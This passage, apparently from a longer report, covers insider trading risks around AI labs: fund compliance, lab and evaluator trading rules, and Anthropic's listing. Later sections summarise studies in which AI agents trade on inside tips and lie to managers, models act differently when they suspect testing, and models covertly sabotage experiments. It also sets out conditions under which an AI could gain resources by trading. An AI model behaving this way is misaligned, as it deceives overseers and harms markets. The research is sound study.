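The Investment Advisers Act requires US investment advisers to have and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of inside information. Large firms usually use an information barrier, in which one team receives confidential information from private companies and another trades public shares. The teams have separate files and often separate offices, and compliance staff control what passes between them. The firm also keeps a restricted list of companies whose shares it may not trade because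 of what someone at the firm knows.

A barrier also helps the firm in court. If one employee knew a secret and another made the trade, the firm can defend itself under Rule 10b5-1 by showing that the second employee was unaware of the secret and that the firm had reasonable policies to prevent trades based on secrets.

Information barriers work badly at a very small fund. Situational Awareness had eight employees as of a June 2026 filing, four of them investment staff. Aschenbrenner was its chief investment officer. If the same person reads a lab's confidential accounts and chooses the fund's public shares, no barrier can separate the two jobs. The reporting on the fund does not describe how it handled this problem.

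A small fund has other options. It can decline a lab's confidential reports and rely on what the lab makes public, though it then knows less about its own investment. It can accept the reports and stop trading any company they might affect until the news is public, but for a fund that invests in AI, that could be most of its portfolio. Or it can have a lawyer read each report first and pass on only what is immaterial or already public, though this is slow and the lawyer may not recognise which details matter to, for example, a memory chip maker.

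The SEC can punish a fund for weak policies without proving that anyone traded illegally. In 2020 the investment firm Ares paid $1 million to settle such a case. One of its employees sat on the board of a listed company, and Ares bought more than a million of the company's shares. The SEC said that Ares's compliance staff approved the purchases without properly checking whether the employee had told colleagues anything important. It did not charge Ares with insider trading.

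### Why the fund's returns prove nothing

Borrowing can turn a good guess into a return as extraordinary as 439% in six months. A fund that holds $4 of shares for every $1 of its own gains 439% if the shares rise by about 110%, before interest. It is not public whether Situational Awareness borrowed that much throughout the first half of the year. There are also thousands of hedge funds, and one that stakes nearly everything on a single industry during a boom has a fair chance of being among the top performers, which newspapers tend to write about.

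An honest investor with a strong opinion may hold the same positions that an insider would choose. Anyone who had been short of legal publishers since 2025, because they expected AI to do more legal work, would have made money when Anthropic released its contract-reviewing plug-in in January 2026. Someone who shorted the same shares the day before the release, after hearing about the plug-in from a friend, might have made almost the same profit per share.

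The loss in July is equally weak evidence of innocence. Knowing a lab's secrets would not have let anyone predict when investors would lose their enthusiasm for memory chips or when a bank would ask for more collateral. A fund can also use a tip in one trade and lose money on others. Someone who trades on a secret can be liable even if that trade loses money.

Investigators would learn more from a sudden change in one position than from the fund's total return. They would want to know whether the fund had bought heavily a day before a contract or launch, whether such a purchase was unusual for it, and who had spoken to whom beforehand. They could not answer these questions from the fund's public filings, which list its holdings on only four days a year, but they might be able to from its banks' records.

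## Trading rules for lab staff, outside evaluators and officials

US law requires investment advisers, but not AI labs, to have written policies against insider trading. A lab that lists its shares has to file its trading policy with its annual report, or explain why it has none. Before a lab lists, what its staff may do depends mostly on their contracts and the lab's own rules.

### What the labs' rules cover

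According to Slashdot, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policies prohibit employees from "using confidential OpenAI information for personal gain, including in prediction ...". The rule doesn't list any companies, so it covers shares in a chip supplier, a competitor or a temp agency. An employee could not argue, as Panuwat did about Medivation's policy, that the rule left out the company whose shares they bought. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, which describes the misconduct that staff can report, classes the use of company information for personal purposes as theft.

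This rule's weakness is that OpenAI has to show the employee used the information. An employee who has bought chip shares every month for years can say they would have bought them anyway.

Google's public code of conduct bans trading any company's stock on nonpublic information. It also forbids all employees, whatever they know, to hedge Google stock or to trade it during periodic blackouts. Those last two rules cover only Google's own shares, so they would not stop a Google DeepMind researcher from buying put options on IBM.

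Trading policies at listed companies usually cover an employee's spouse and household. Many don't cover event contracts, because companies wrote the policies for securities (Cleary Gottlieb, *Betting on Company Information*, 2026). They also often apply only to directors, officers and the employees most likely to see financial secrets (*Prediction Markets*, 2026). The search rankings that Michele Spagnuolo allegedly bet on would not have affected Google's share price, according to Skadden's *How to Stay Ahead of the Risk That Your Insiders Could Trade* (2026), so a policy designed to protect shareholders might not have covered the people who could see those rankings.

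Some employers' insider trading policies now cover prediction markets. According to Intelligize, the web-hosting company GoDaddy said in April 2026 that its policy does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* (2026) advises companies to bind contractors as well as employees, and to forbid them to help others bet. A lab's contractors could include the freelance experts who write its training material and can see which jobs it wants its next model to do.

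Ropes & Gray (2026) argue that betting on a customer's or supplier's secret breaches the duty of confidentiality even if the secret is not material under securities law. An OpenAI employee who bet on a chipmaker's launch date could therefore get OpenAI into trouble with the chipmaker.

### Blackouts, advance approval and preset plans

Most listed companies bar staff from trading company shares from around the end of each quarter until shortly after results are published. These blackouts work for secrets about earnings, which are reported on a schedule, but AI releases follow no such schedule. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, about three weeks after Alphabet's quarterly results, when an earnings blackout would normally have been over. Alphabet's shares rose more than 10% in the following week, though partly on other news.

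A lab could tie its blackouts to releases instead. OpenAI made nine major releases in a little under two years. If it had banned staff from trading for four weeks before each one, the bans would have covered more than a third of that time. Blackouts tied to releases would also miss other kinds of announcements, like Anthropic's COBOL post.

Under an advance approval rule, employees ask the compliance department before they trade, and it checks a list of restricted companies. A company planning a takeover may need to list only the target, but a lab with a new model might have to list hundreds of companies and guess which ones. For example, few people at Anthropic could have known in February 2026 that IBM belonged on such a list.

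The list can also reveal the secret. If a lab suddenly restricts trading in six legal publishers, everyone who reads the list can guess what the lab is about to release. Banks avoid this by keeping a second list that only compliance staff see, and using it to review trades afterwards. Even then, an employee can infer something from a refused request. Approval also does not protect an employee who hid what they knew from compliance staff. Ropes & Gray notes that existing approval systems don't cover event contracts, so an employee can bet on those without anyone noticing.

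The third control is a preset trading plan, often called a 10b5-1 plan after the SEC rule that allows it. An employee who has no inside information gives a broker written instructions, for example to sell 500 shares on the first of every month. Those sales can legally go ahead even if the employee later learns that a training run has failed. Under changes that took effect in 2023, ordinary employees must wait 30 days before the first trade, and directors and officers must wait at least 90.

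A plan doesn't protect someone who already has inside information when they set it up. In 2024 a jury convicted Terren Peizer, the chairman of the health company Ontrak, of insider trading through such plans. He had set them up in 2021 after learning that Ontrak might lose its largest customer, and started selling the next trading day. Plans also don't prevent separate trades in another company's shares, and Intelligize points out that they can't cover prediction markets.

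The Federal Reserve faces a similar problem, because its interest rate decisions move almost every share price, but its solution is simpler. In 2022, after criticism of several officials' trades, it banned its policymakers and senior staff from buying individual shares or funds that invest in a single industry. They must give 45 days' notice of other trades, can't withdraw that notice, and must hold what they buy for at least a year.

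A lab that adopted these rules would not have to predict which companies a model will affect. An employee who learned of a launch three weeks ahead could not trade before it, but one who knew of a five-year plan to build data centers could still trade on it after the notice period. The lab would need a separate ban on event contracts about AI. The rules would annoy staff who like picking shares and could make hiring a little harder. For people who see unreleased models, these rules still seem better than a list of restricted companies.

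### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Like most newly listed companies, it had a lock-up, an agreement that stops existing shareholders from selling for a while. The terms below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The day counts start from the prospectus date, which appears to be 18 November.

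| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic files for a listing |
| 2 November | An amended filing gives third-quarter results |
| 19 November | Trading begins; staff can sell up to 10% of their restricted shares |
| 15 December | Earliest date for a second group of restricted shares |
| 5 January, 19 January and 2 February 2027 | Earliest dates for further groups |

The first-day allowance covered up to 316 million shares held by current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. At the offer price, those shares were worth about $26 billion.

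A lock-up is mainly meant to stop heavy selling from pushing the price down. It also blocks insider trading, but it expires on schedule whatever the sellers know. The January dates fall after the end of Anthropic's fourth quarter and probably before it publishes the results. If Anthropic has a normal blackout then, staff whose shares come out of the lock-up could sell them only through preset plans.

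In July 2026 Anthropic was discussing with advisers whether to make all its staff use such plans, but had not decided, according to 董 in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*. This would be very unusual, since only 13% of S&P 100 companies require or encourage even their directors and executives to trade solely through plans. Anthropic reportedly wanted to keep sharing information freely inside the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives staff a long talk twice a month and writes candidly on Slack, the office messaging service. The more staff learn this way, the harder it is to say that any of them had no inside information when they sold shares.

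The listing also makes more of Anthropic's finances public. Its amended filing reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and commitments to buy $895.4 billion of computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Finance staff who see such a change coming now have to wait until Anthropic publishes it before they can sell. Outsiders can compare the total commitments with the contracts suppliers have announced, and look for a supplier that has not yet announced one.

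Anthropic doesn't have to publish everything that would move its share price. Nasdaq's rules call for prompt disclosure of material news, but allow a company to wait if it can keep the news secret and publishing would harm its plans. Anthropic could usually wait to publish a striking test result from an unfinished model. But it has to report certain events, such as the departure of its chief executive, within four business days.

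Anthropic's directors and senior officers have to report trades in its shares within two business days. They may not short the shares, and they have to hand over any profit from buying and selling them within six months. These rules don't apply to most researchers. They also don't cover other companies' shares, so an Anthropic executive who bought put options on IBM would not have to report the trade publicly.

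### Evaluators inside the labs

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, company equipment, office space and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI described similar arrangements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, so they may know as much as many employees do.

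Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating". This removes an obvious reason to write a favorable report, but on its own it does little to prevent insider trading. An evaluator who owns no Anthropic shares could still short a software company, bet on a release date, or buy shares in Amazon, which owns nearly 15% of Anthropic (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*).

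Accenture is the clearest example of the problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes plans for the consulting firm's AI business to test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the lab. Accenture was also among the technology vendors in Gong's study, whose shares did badly after the COBOL announcement. An Accenture evaluator who saw a similar tool before its release would have a reason to sell Accenture shares, and a rule about Anthropic shares would not prevent that. The sale could well be illegal, because the evaluator works for Accenture and would presumably have promised Anthropic confidentiality.

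Evaluators also know what their reports will conclude before anyone else does. An evaluator who traded on that knowledge before publication would be in much the same position as the Wall Street Journal reporter in *Carpenter*. Anthropic wrote in September that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A future standard could easily require them to follow the same trading rules as the lab's staff, including the rules on event contracts.

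### Officials who test models

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models before release. A general ethics rule forbids federal employees to use nonpublic information for private gain. Conflict-of-interest law can also stop them from working on matters that affect their investments, though it exempts small holdings.

The STOCK Act of 2012 confirmed that members of Congress, their staff and other federal officials owe a duty of trust over material nonpublic information they learn through their work. Whether the trader owed a duty is one of the hardest questions in a shadow trading case, and the Act settles it for these officials. If a government tester shorts a legal publisher after seeing a new model, the SEC doesn't have to rely on the wording of an employer's trading policy to establish that duty. It still has to show that the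 information was material to the publisher and that the tester knew it when they traded.

Insider trading cases can be hard to prove. In February 2020 Senator Richard Burr sold shares worth between $628,000 and $1.7 million, shortly before the market crashed over Covid-19. He had been receiving briefings as a senator, but said he relied on public news reports. The Justice Department and the SEC investigated but brought no charges.

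The Act also requires members of Congress and senior officials to publicly report trades of more than $1,000 within 45 days. The engineers who test models are usually too junior to have to file these reports. Some must list their investments for their agency's ethics office once a year, but the lists aren't public. An engineer's trade the day before a model's release could therefore go unnoticed unless the broker or a regulator spotted it.

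Britain also tests models before release, through its AI Security Institute. Britain kept a version of the EU's market abuse rules after leaving the EU, so a tester who traded RELX shares in London on confidential information about an AI tool for legal work could be liable without breaching any duty.

### Publishing capabilities sooner

All these rules are meant to stop people from trading on secrets. Labs could also keep the secrets for less time. If a lab finishes testing a model 60 days before its release and publishes the scores 10 days after testing instead of at release, it cuts the time insiders have to trade on those scores by five-sixths.

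Traders could still profit after publication, since investors can take weeks to react, as they did to DeepSeek's training cost. But anyone could then trade on the news legally, without betraying an employer. Earlier publication would also give customers, workers and competitors more time to prepare, the kind of benefit Hirshleifer thought public forecasts could have.

The main drawback is that rivals would learn more too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It has an obvious commercial interest in saying this, but the concern is reasonable. A detailed account of how a lab sped up its research would help others do the same, including labs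 that take fewer precautions.

Early scores can also be wrong. A model may do worse after safety training, or the lab may never release it. Shareholders could sue a publicly traded lab that advertised a promising result and then didn't release a model that matched it, so the lab's lawyers will tend to prefer that it not disclose early scores.

Disclosing some secrets would harm labs much less than disclosing others. Announcing a launch date as soon as the lab has settled on it would ruin most insider bets on that date, but it would also let competitors plan around the launch and embarrass the lab if the date slips. Publishing what a finished model can do reveals less than publishing how the lab trained it, though rivals can learn what is possible even from a score. METR was able to publish its broadest conclusions about risk freely, which suggests that labs can, to some extent, disclose what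 a model can do without revealing how they trained it. Orders for chips and data centers are harder to disclose early, because announcing them before signing would weaken a lab's position with suppliers.

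## Apollo Research's test of an AI trader that received an inside tip

Labs write their trading rules for people, but AI agents now do some of the research inside labs and can read the same unpublished results. In 2023 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 an inside tip in a simulated trading job. GPT-4 traded on the tip about three times in four and usually hid this from its manager. GPT-4 is long out of date, and later models did better in Apollo's other tests. But the published reruns of the trading scenario used fairly small open models, so it is unclear how the strongest current models would behave.

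### The 2023 experiment

Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn told GPT-4 that it was Alpha, the automated trader at a fictional firm called WhiteStone. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?* describes how they simulated the situation in text, using invented emails, market data and earlier trades. GPT-4 could consult a stock-analysis tool, message a colleague or trade. If it traded, it had to tell its manager, Amy, what it had based the decision on. It also wrote out its reasoning in a space that Amy supposedly could not see.

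The researchers put Alpha under pressure in several ways, which Manabat lists in a law journal note on AI and insider trading. Amy wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results. Alpha searched for low- and medium-risk trades and found nothing promising. A colleague predicted a general market downturn. Then another employee told Alpha about an unannounced merger and warned that management disapproved of trading on such news.

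GPT-4 bought the shares in about 75% of 300 runs. In 78% of those trades, its report to Amy left out the tip. In one run it had reasoned beforehand, "I must mention only the public market data in my message". After the misleading reports, the researchers asked whether it had known about the merger, and it denied this 88% of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives 51%, so about half of all runs ended with an insider trade, a misleading report and a lie.

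Apollo showed a recording of a similar conversation at the British government's AI summit in November 2023. Hogg (2023) reports in *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* that the model at first rejected the trade as too risky. The user then said that the announcement was hours away and that a downturn could put the company out of business. The model made the trade, reasoning that "the risk associated with not acting seems to outweigh the insider trading risk".

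The researchers also changed the instructions and the amount of pressure. The last column below multiplies the two before it.

| Version of the scenario | Traded on the tip | Hid the tip, if it traded | Traded and hid it, out of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pressure | 75% | 78% | 59% |
| Instructions discouraged illegal trades | 8% | 95% | 8% |
| No email about the firm's poor results | 10% | 61% | 6% |
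| No pressure at all | 0% | – | 0% |

The 95% in the second row applies to very few trades, because discouraging illegal trades cut the share of runs with a hidden insider trade from 59% to 8%. The zero in the last row is less certain, because Live Science's *ChatGPT will lie, cheat and use insider trading when under pressure* reported that no version reduced the rate to zero.

### Whether GPT-4 was only playing a part

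Critics object that the researchers staged the scenario too heavily for it to show much about how a model would behave on a real trading desk. The prompt included pre-written thoughts for Alpha before each of its simulated earlier actions. One of them weighed the profit from inside information against the risk to the firm "if we are caught", so GPT-4's character was already treating the law as a business risk before the model had generated any text.

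The warning about management was also fairly mild. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, argue that most people would take it to mean they should not make the trade, but that this is not obvious to a language model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether the model was being deceptive, since the prompt in effect told it to play a character, and an actor who lies on stage is not trying to fool the audience.

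Scheurer and colleagues said they had deliberately searched for situations in which models misbehave. They called their test a single scenario and declined to draw firm conclusions about how often models would lie in real use. They also noted that nobody had instructed GPT-4 to deceive anyone. This is a good answer to the complaint about realism, since one example is enough to show that something can happen. It does not settle whether the model was role-playing, but that question matters less to a firm that connects an agent to a real brokerage account, because the order is real whether or not the model was role-playing.

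Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested the role-play question on two newer open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Shkolnikov compared the probabilities each model assigned to possible answers when Alpha had to say whether it had received inside information. The preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points stronger in Gemma and 13 points stronger in Qwen when Amy did not yet know about it than when she already knew. The models' answers depended on whether a lie could work, so they were not just continuing a story about a crooked trader. But the effect nearly vanished in Qwen when the question was worded negatively.

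Shkolnikov also found that giving the models a goal and a reason to hide the tip had much less effect than telling them how to hide it. Adding an instruction to describe the trade as the result of public analysis raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Apollo's prompt included no such instruction, which makes GPT-4's 78% harder to attribute to the script alone. Shkolnikov concludes that none of these experiments shows a model deceiving people for a goal of its own, because the prompt or the training data could have supplied both the goal and the strategy.

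### What newer models do

In the first attempt to repeat the result, a group at the Bank of Italy could not get models to make the trade. About a year later, the group reported success with a related scenario. *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would break basic rules of financial ethics, such as the ban on misusing customers' money, and left deception for later. Biancotti and colleagues suspected that most models treated breaking the law as a drawback to weigh against the benefits. OpenAI's o1-preview seemed to be the exception.

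The largest rerun of Apollo's scenario appeared in October 2026 in *When Agents Collude*, by Onyame, Zhou and colleagues. They tested seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, released in 2024 and early 2025. They combined four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, with five kinds of pressure, and ran each combination 100 times per model. They also compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third decided on the trade and reported it.

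| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip, if it traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept lying when asked, if it had hidden the tip | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, out of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams were about twice as likely to trade, but hardly more likely to lie once they had traded. When the firm's survival was at stake, they traded in 95.6% of runs. Part of the gap in trading may come from how the researchers divided the work. The information agent was assigned to pass on relevant market signals, including private ones, so the agent that decided on the trade received the tip as a routine report from another agent on its team.

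After training, the models traded on the tip and lied about it much less often. Onyame and colleagues first trained them on general examples of honesty unrelated to trading, and the share of team runs with an insider trade fell from 68% to 37%. In a second stage, each model wrote its own answers while a small, honesty-trained model corrected the probabilities word by word. After both stages, the share of runs in which teams traded, hid the tip and kept lying fell from 62% to 15%. For single agents, it fell from 31% to 6%. Another AI model scored the runs, so some may be misclassified.

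Stronger models still break trading rules in simulations, though the best evidence does not involve inside tips. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models trade under rules such as limits on short selling and bans on reselling shares the same day. GPT-6 Astra broke such a rule in 8.0% of the orders it submitted, Claude Fable in 11.5% and Kimi K3 in 11.8%. Some of these violations may have been honest mistakes, because the prompts left out a few of the figures needed to check an order. GPT-6 Astra had 3.2% of its orders rejected when told to be conservative and 14.6% when told to be aggressive, though these rejections include simple errors such as overspending.

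Apollo has moved on to broader tests. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in 5.12% of runs across 24 simulated environments, and GPT-5 in 2.46%. A version of GPT-5 trained only to be helpful did so in 28.36%, so safety training probably greatly reduced this behavior. In November 2025, Apollo's *Scheming research* noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still sometimes broke rules or denied what it had done.

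Low rates may partly reflect models recognising that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that signs of this rose from 1–2% in one Claude model to 20.6% in experimental models, and that removing the awareness increased covert misbehaviour. The evidence for GPT-5 is weaker, and Apollo withdrew one of its arguments that the model behaved better when it suspected a test. The trading scenario is especially easy to recognise because it has been public since 2023, so descriptions of Alpha and Amy are very probably in newer models' training data.

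### When the secret is the lab's own progress

Apollo's tip made the decision unusually simple because it named the company, implied that the price would rise, and came with a warning that trading on it was wrong. A research agent checking test results at a lab might instead see that an unreleased model reviews contracts as well as a lawyer, without being told that this is inside information. To profit, the agent would have to realize that the model could affect legal publishers, judge whether investors would care, and guess when the lab will release it.

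Today's agents can probably manage the first step, but experienced traders often fail at the others. An agent with access to a launch calendar and a prediction market would have a much easier task.

An agent could also cause harm without trading, by passing the secret on. An employee might ask the lab's internal assistant for investment ideas and get an answer shaped by documents the employee is not allowed to see. This could happen without the model deceiving anyone, if nobody had told it which facts to keep out of its answers. Apollo's scenario, in which the model knows about the ban and lies, would not detect this kind of leak.

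No published experiment seems to have tested whether an agent will trade on a lab's unpublished results or leak them to someone who trades. The nearest is *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which placed 12 models in a simulated AI lab as research agents with access to internal messages and code. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with an experiment it had objected to in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models did not. In a separate simulation of a start-up that was closing down, GPT-5.5 helped the founder hide a suspicious payment from investors. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that produce failures, so these rates do not carry over to ordinary use. The results do show that some models will use their access against the people they work for, but none of these agents stood to make money.

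Researchers could easily adapt Apollo's test by replacing the merger email with a surprising test result, giving the agent a trading account for some unrelated purpose, and varying how clearly the lab had labelled the result as confidential. They would learn the most from the version with no label and no pressure, since it is closest to an ordinary day at a lab.

### Who is liable for an agent's trade

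Under US law, insider trading requires someone who knew the inside information and meant to deceive. Software is not a legal person, so Michael and colleagues expect the SEC to ask who approved the model's data, whether anyone knew the data included inside information, and whether anyone checked the model's output.

A user who gave the agent the tip is the obvious defendant. Liability is harder to judge when the instructions are vaguer. Suppose a lab employee connects a personal trading agent to their work email and tells it to make as much money as possible. The agent finds a launch plan and shorts a software company. The employee never told it to use the plan, but they knew what was in their inbox, and courts can treat deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it. People do seem to delegate this way. Scientific American described experiments in which participants could profit by cheating.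 When they delegated the task to an algorithm by setting it a goal, dishonest behaviour rose to 88%, and they mostly chose goals that rewarded cheating rather than explicitly telling it to cheat.

The employee who asks an internal assistant for investment ideas is in a different position. If the answer draws on a document they have never seen and does not reveal its contents, the employee neither knows the inside information nor intends to trade on it. Quite possibly nobody would have broken insider trading law, even though the trade would be based on the lab's secret.

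An outsider might also escape liability. *Dirks* requires the tipper to have benefited, but a customer-service agent that reveals a launch date gets no benefit, and no person at the lab meant to tip anyone. A customer who trades on the date would resemble the football coach who overheard a company director at a track meet, unless the customer had promised to keep the lab's information confidential. The customer could still be liable in the European Union, where liability doesn't require a breach of duty.

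Michael and colleagues warn that although a firm is not automatically treated as knowing everything its employees know, courts may attribute to it the knowledge of staff whose job is to choose the model's data, approve its use or supervise its trades. Most AI labs are neither brokers nor investment advisers, so US law does not require them to have policies against the misuse of inside information. But the SEC can fine an employer that recklessly ignored signs that a person under its control was likely to trade on inside information. An AI agent does not count as a person under this rule, so the SEC would probably have to base its case on whoever was running the agent.

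European financial regulators place more responsibility on the firm. EU rules require investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them, monitor them in real time and keep records, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents. The EU's markets regulator holds a firm fully responsible for an algorithm even when another company supplied it. This is awkward for a firm that rents a model over the internet, because the supplier can update the model after the firm has finished testing it.

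The developer is the least likely defendant in the United States. A company that sells a general-purpose model usually doesn't know when a customer has given the model a merger tip. The SEC can charge someone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial help to a person who breaks the law, but it would first need to find the person who broke it. The SEC's case against the developer would be stronger if the developer had marketed the model for trading while hiding tests in which the model traded on tips.

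A lab that uses its own model to trade on its own secret results is the model's developer and user, and also owns the secret. US insider trading law would probably allow this if the agent traded with the lab's money. If the agent instead traded on a chip supplier's confidential plans, prosecutors would still have to find someone at the lab who knew about it.

### Following an AI's analysis as a defence

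Someone with inside information could ask a chatbot about a stock before buying it, and later say they traded on its advice. Axelrod and Engelmyer, in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*, argue that this might create reasonable doubt. Suspects could already collect supporting articles with a search engine, but an AI model can produce a convincing, tailored investment case in a minute.

The defence can work only where a court requires proof that the trader used the secret. Under the SEC's rule, knowing the secret is enough, so the chatbot's advice is irrelevant. In *SEC v. Adler*, a 1998 civil case, the federal appeals court in Atlanta required use, but it allowed a strong inference that anyone who had inside information when they traded had used it. The trader could try to rebut that inference. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply it in criminal cases, so a lab employee facing criminal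 charges in California would have the best chance with this defence. Axelrod and Engelmyer add that the Supreme Court recently told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law, which could weaken the SEC's rule elsewhere.

The chat history could easily defeat the defence. Suppose an engineer reads the draft announcement of a legal tool at 2:00, asks a chatbot at 2:05 for reasons to short legal publishers, and places the order at 2:15. The question shows that the engineer had already chosen the industry and the direction of the trade. A jury would probably find this as telling as the seven minutes between Panuwat's email and his first purchase. The defence would be more believable if the engineer had asked the chatbot for ideas every month, in neutral terms, and had usually followed its advice.

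It also fails if the person typed the secret into the chat, because the analysis then depends on the secret. Calling the result a mosaic doesn't help much either, however many public facts the AI model combined with the secret.

### Limiting what an agent can read

Apollo's results suggest that instructions alone are a weak control, since GPT-4 still made the trade 8% of the time when discouraged from doing so. Michael and colleagues recommend controlling access to information instead. A firm can store each client's or deal's data separately and let a model read it only after someone has approved the purpose. It can also record when the information arrived, because old secrets often stop being material. They also warn that an agent working on several deals may save what it learns to a shared store, where another team's agent can find it. Employees should not be able to use a model to get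 the contents of files they aren't allowed to open.

This is harder for a lab, because a research agent needs to see unpublished results to do its job. The lab could still keep release calendars and supplier contracts away from agents that only write code, and make sure that no agent with access to its secrets can place trades, move money or reach a prediction market. An agent could still pass its conclusions to a person or another agent that has those permissions, so the lab would have to monitor those exchanges too.

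Secrets also leak through tools the employer does not control. Manabat cites one survey in which 80% of American office workers used AI at work but only 22% relied solely on tools from their employer, and another in which 38% of employees shared sensitive work information with AI tools. An AI lab may therefore hold its customers' merger plans and unpublished earnings as well as its own results. Staff or agents who could read customers' conversations would have far more inside information to trade on than news of the lab's next model.

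Records help investigators more with agents than with people. A log can list every document an agent opened before an order, whereas Panuwat could say that he did not remember reading an email. An agent's stated reasons are much less reliable than its log. Claude Fable became more likely to accept an order that broke the rules when Luo and colleagues also showed it the trader's explanation, though an explicit instruction to check the rules reduced the error. In Apollo's scenario, a supervisor who read only Alpha's report would have seen a sensible trade based on public data. Apollo's researchers also knew in advance which share to check, but a supervisor looking for a leaked merger in a real firm would not.

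## Whether AI systems could gain resources by trading

In Apollo's scenario, GPT-4 traded for its employer and kept none of the profit. Some researchers worry about a system making money for its own purposes. They argue that money helps with almost any goal, that software can place trades over the internet, and that a system inside an AI lab would know about coming advances before other traders.

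AI agents have traded a lot of real money, mostly for their users and mostly at a loss. No publicly documented case shows one secretly trading for itself. The arithmetic below suggests that a typical secret about a new model is worth tens of thousands of dollars to a trader, and that only a rare one is worth millions.

### Why money would help an AI system

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess would have reasons to acquire resources, because more computing power would help it win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that very different systems could end up pursuing the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with so many final goals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom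 mentioned that a very capable system might earn money or steal it.

The argument is about what would be useful to a system that plans towards a lasting goal. It doesn't establish that labs will build such systems, and a model that answers a question and stops has no use for savings. But the goal could be an ordinary one. An agent told to keep a project running would have a reason to look for more money if its budget were nearly gone.

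*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, treats making money as one part of autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself onto new computers and pays for them. If renting an AI chip costs $2.50 an hour and one copy of a model needs eight chips, the copy costs $480 a day to run. A few tens of thousands of dollars would keep it running for months, but would be far too little to train a new leading model.

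### Six conditions

For trading to give a system resources of its own, all of these have to hold:

- It has information that other traders lack, or analyses public information better than they do.
- It has money to start with.
- It can place orders.
- It can trade enough to matter without moving prices against itself.
- It controls the proceeds.
- Nobody notices in time to stop it or freeze the money.

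If each of the six conditions had an even chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold one time in 64. However, a willing human could supply the starting money, the account and control of the proceeds, leaving three conditions and a one in eight chance. These odds are invented, but a human accomplice would clearly make it much easier for an AI system to gain resources by trading. The arrangement would then closely resemble ordinary insider trading, with the AI system as the tipper.

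### How language models have traded in live markets

An AI system that could beat the market using public information would not need inside information to make money. Several groups have tested whether language models can do this by giving them accounts and letting them trade at live prices without human help.

The start-up Nof1 ran the best-known AI trading contest, Alpha Arena. In its first season, six models traded cryptocurrency for just over two weeks using the same prompts. Two made money, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts the worst loss at 63%, slightly more than ForkLog's figures imply. In a later season, eight models traded US technology shares in four contests with different rules. One contest allowed heavy borrowing, and another showed the models how their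 rivals were doing. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that the accounts lost about a third of their money overall.

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models bet real money on event contracts at Kalshi. The models made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes and could put at most 15% of an account into one market. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes ten models trading mainly currencies with identical tools and borrowing limits. The most favourable result in the table comes from a share-trading contest that the website Aigazine described.

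| Contest | Length | Starting sum per model | Result | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency, to November 2025 | Just over 2 weeks | $10,000 | +22% to −59%; 2 of 6 made money | Bitcoin: about 0% |
| Alpha Arena, US technology shares | 2 weeks | $10,000 in each of 4 contests | About −33% overall; 6 of 32 results in profit | Cash: 0% |
| Share contest, late November 2025 to January 2026 | About 2 months | $100,000 | Best +8.2%; 4 of 8 beat the index | S&P 500: +2.3% |
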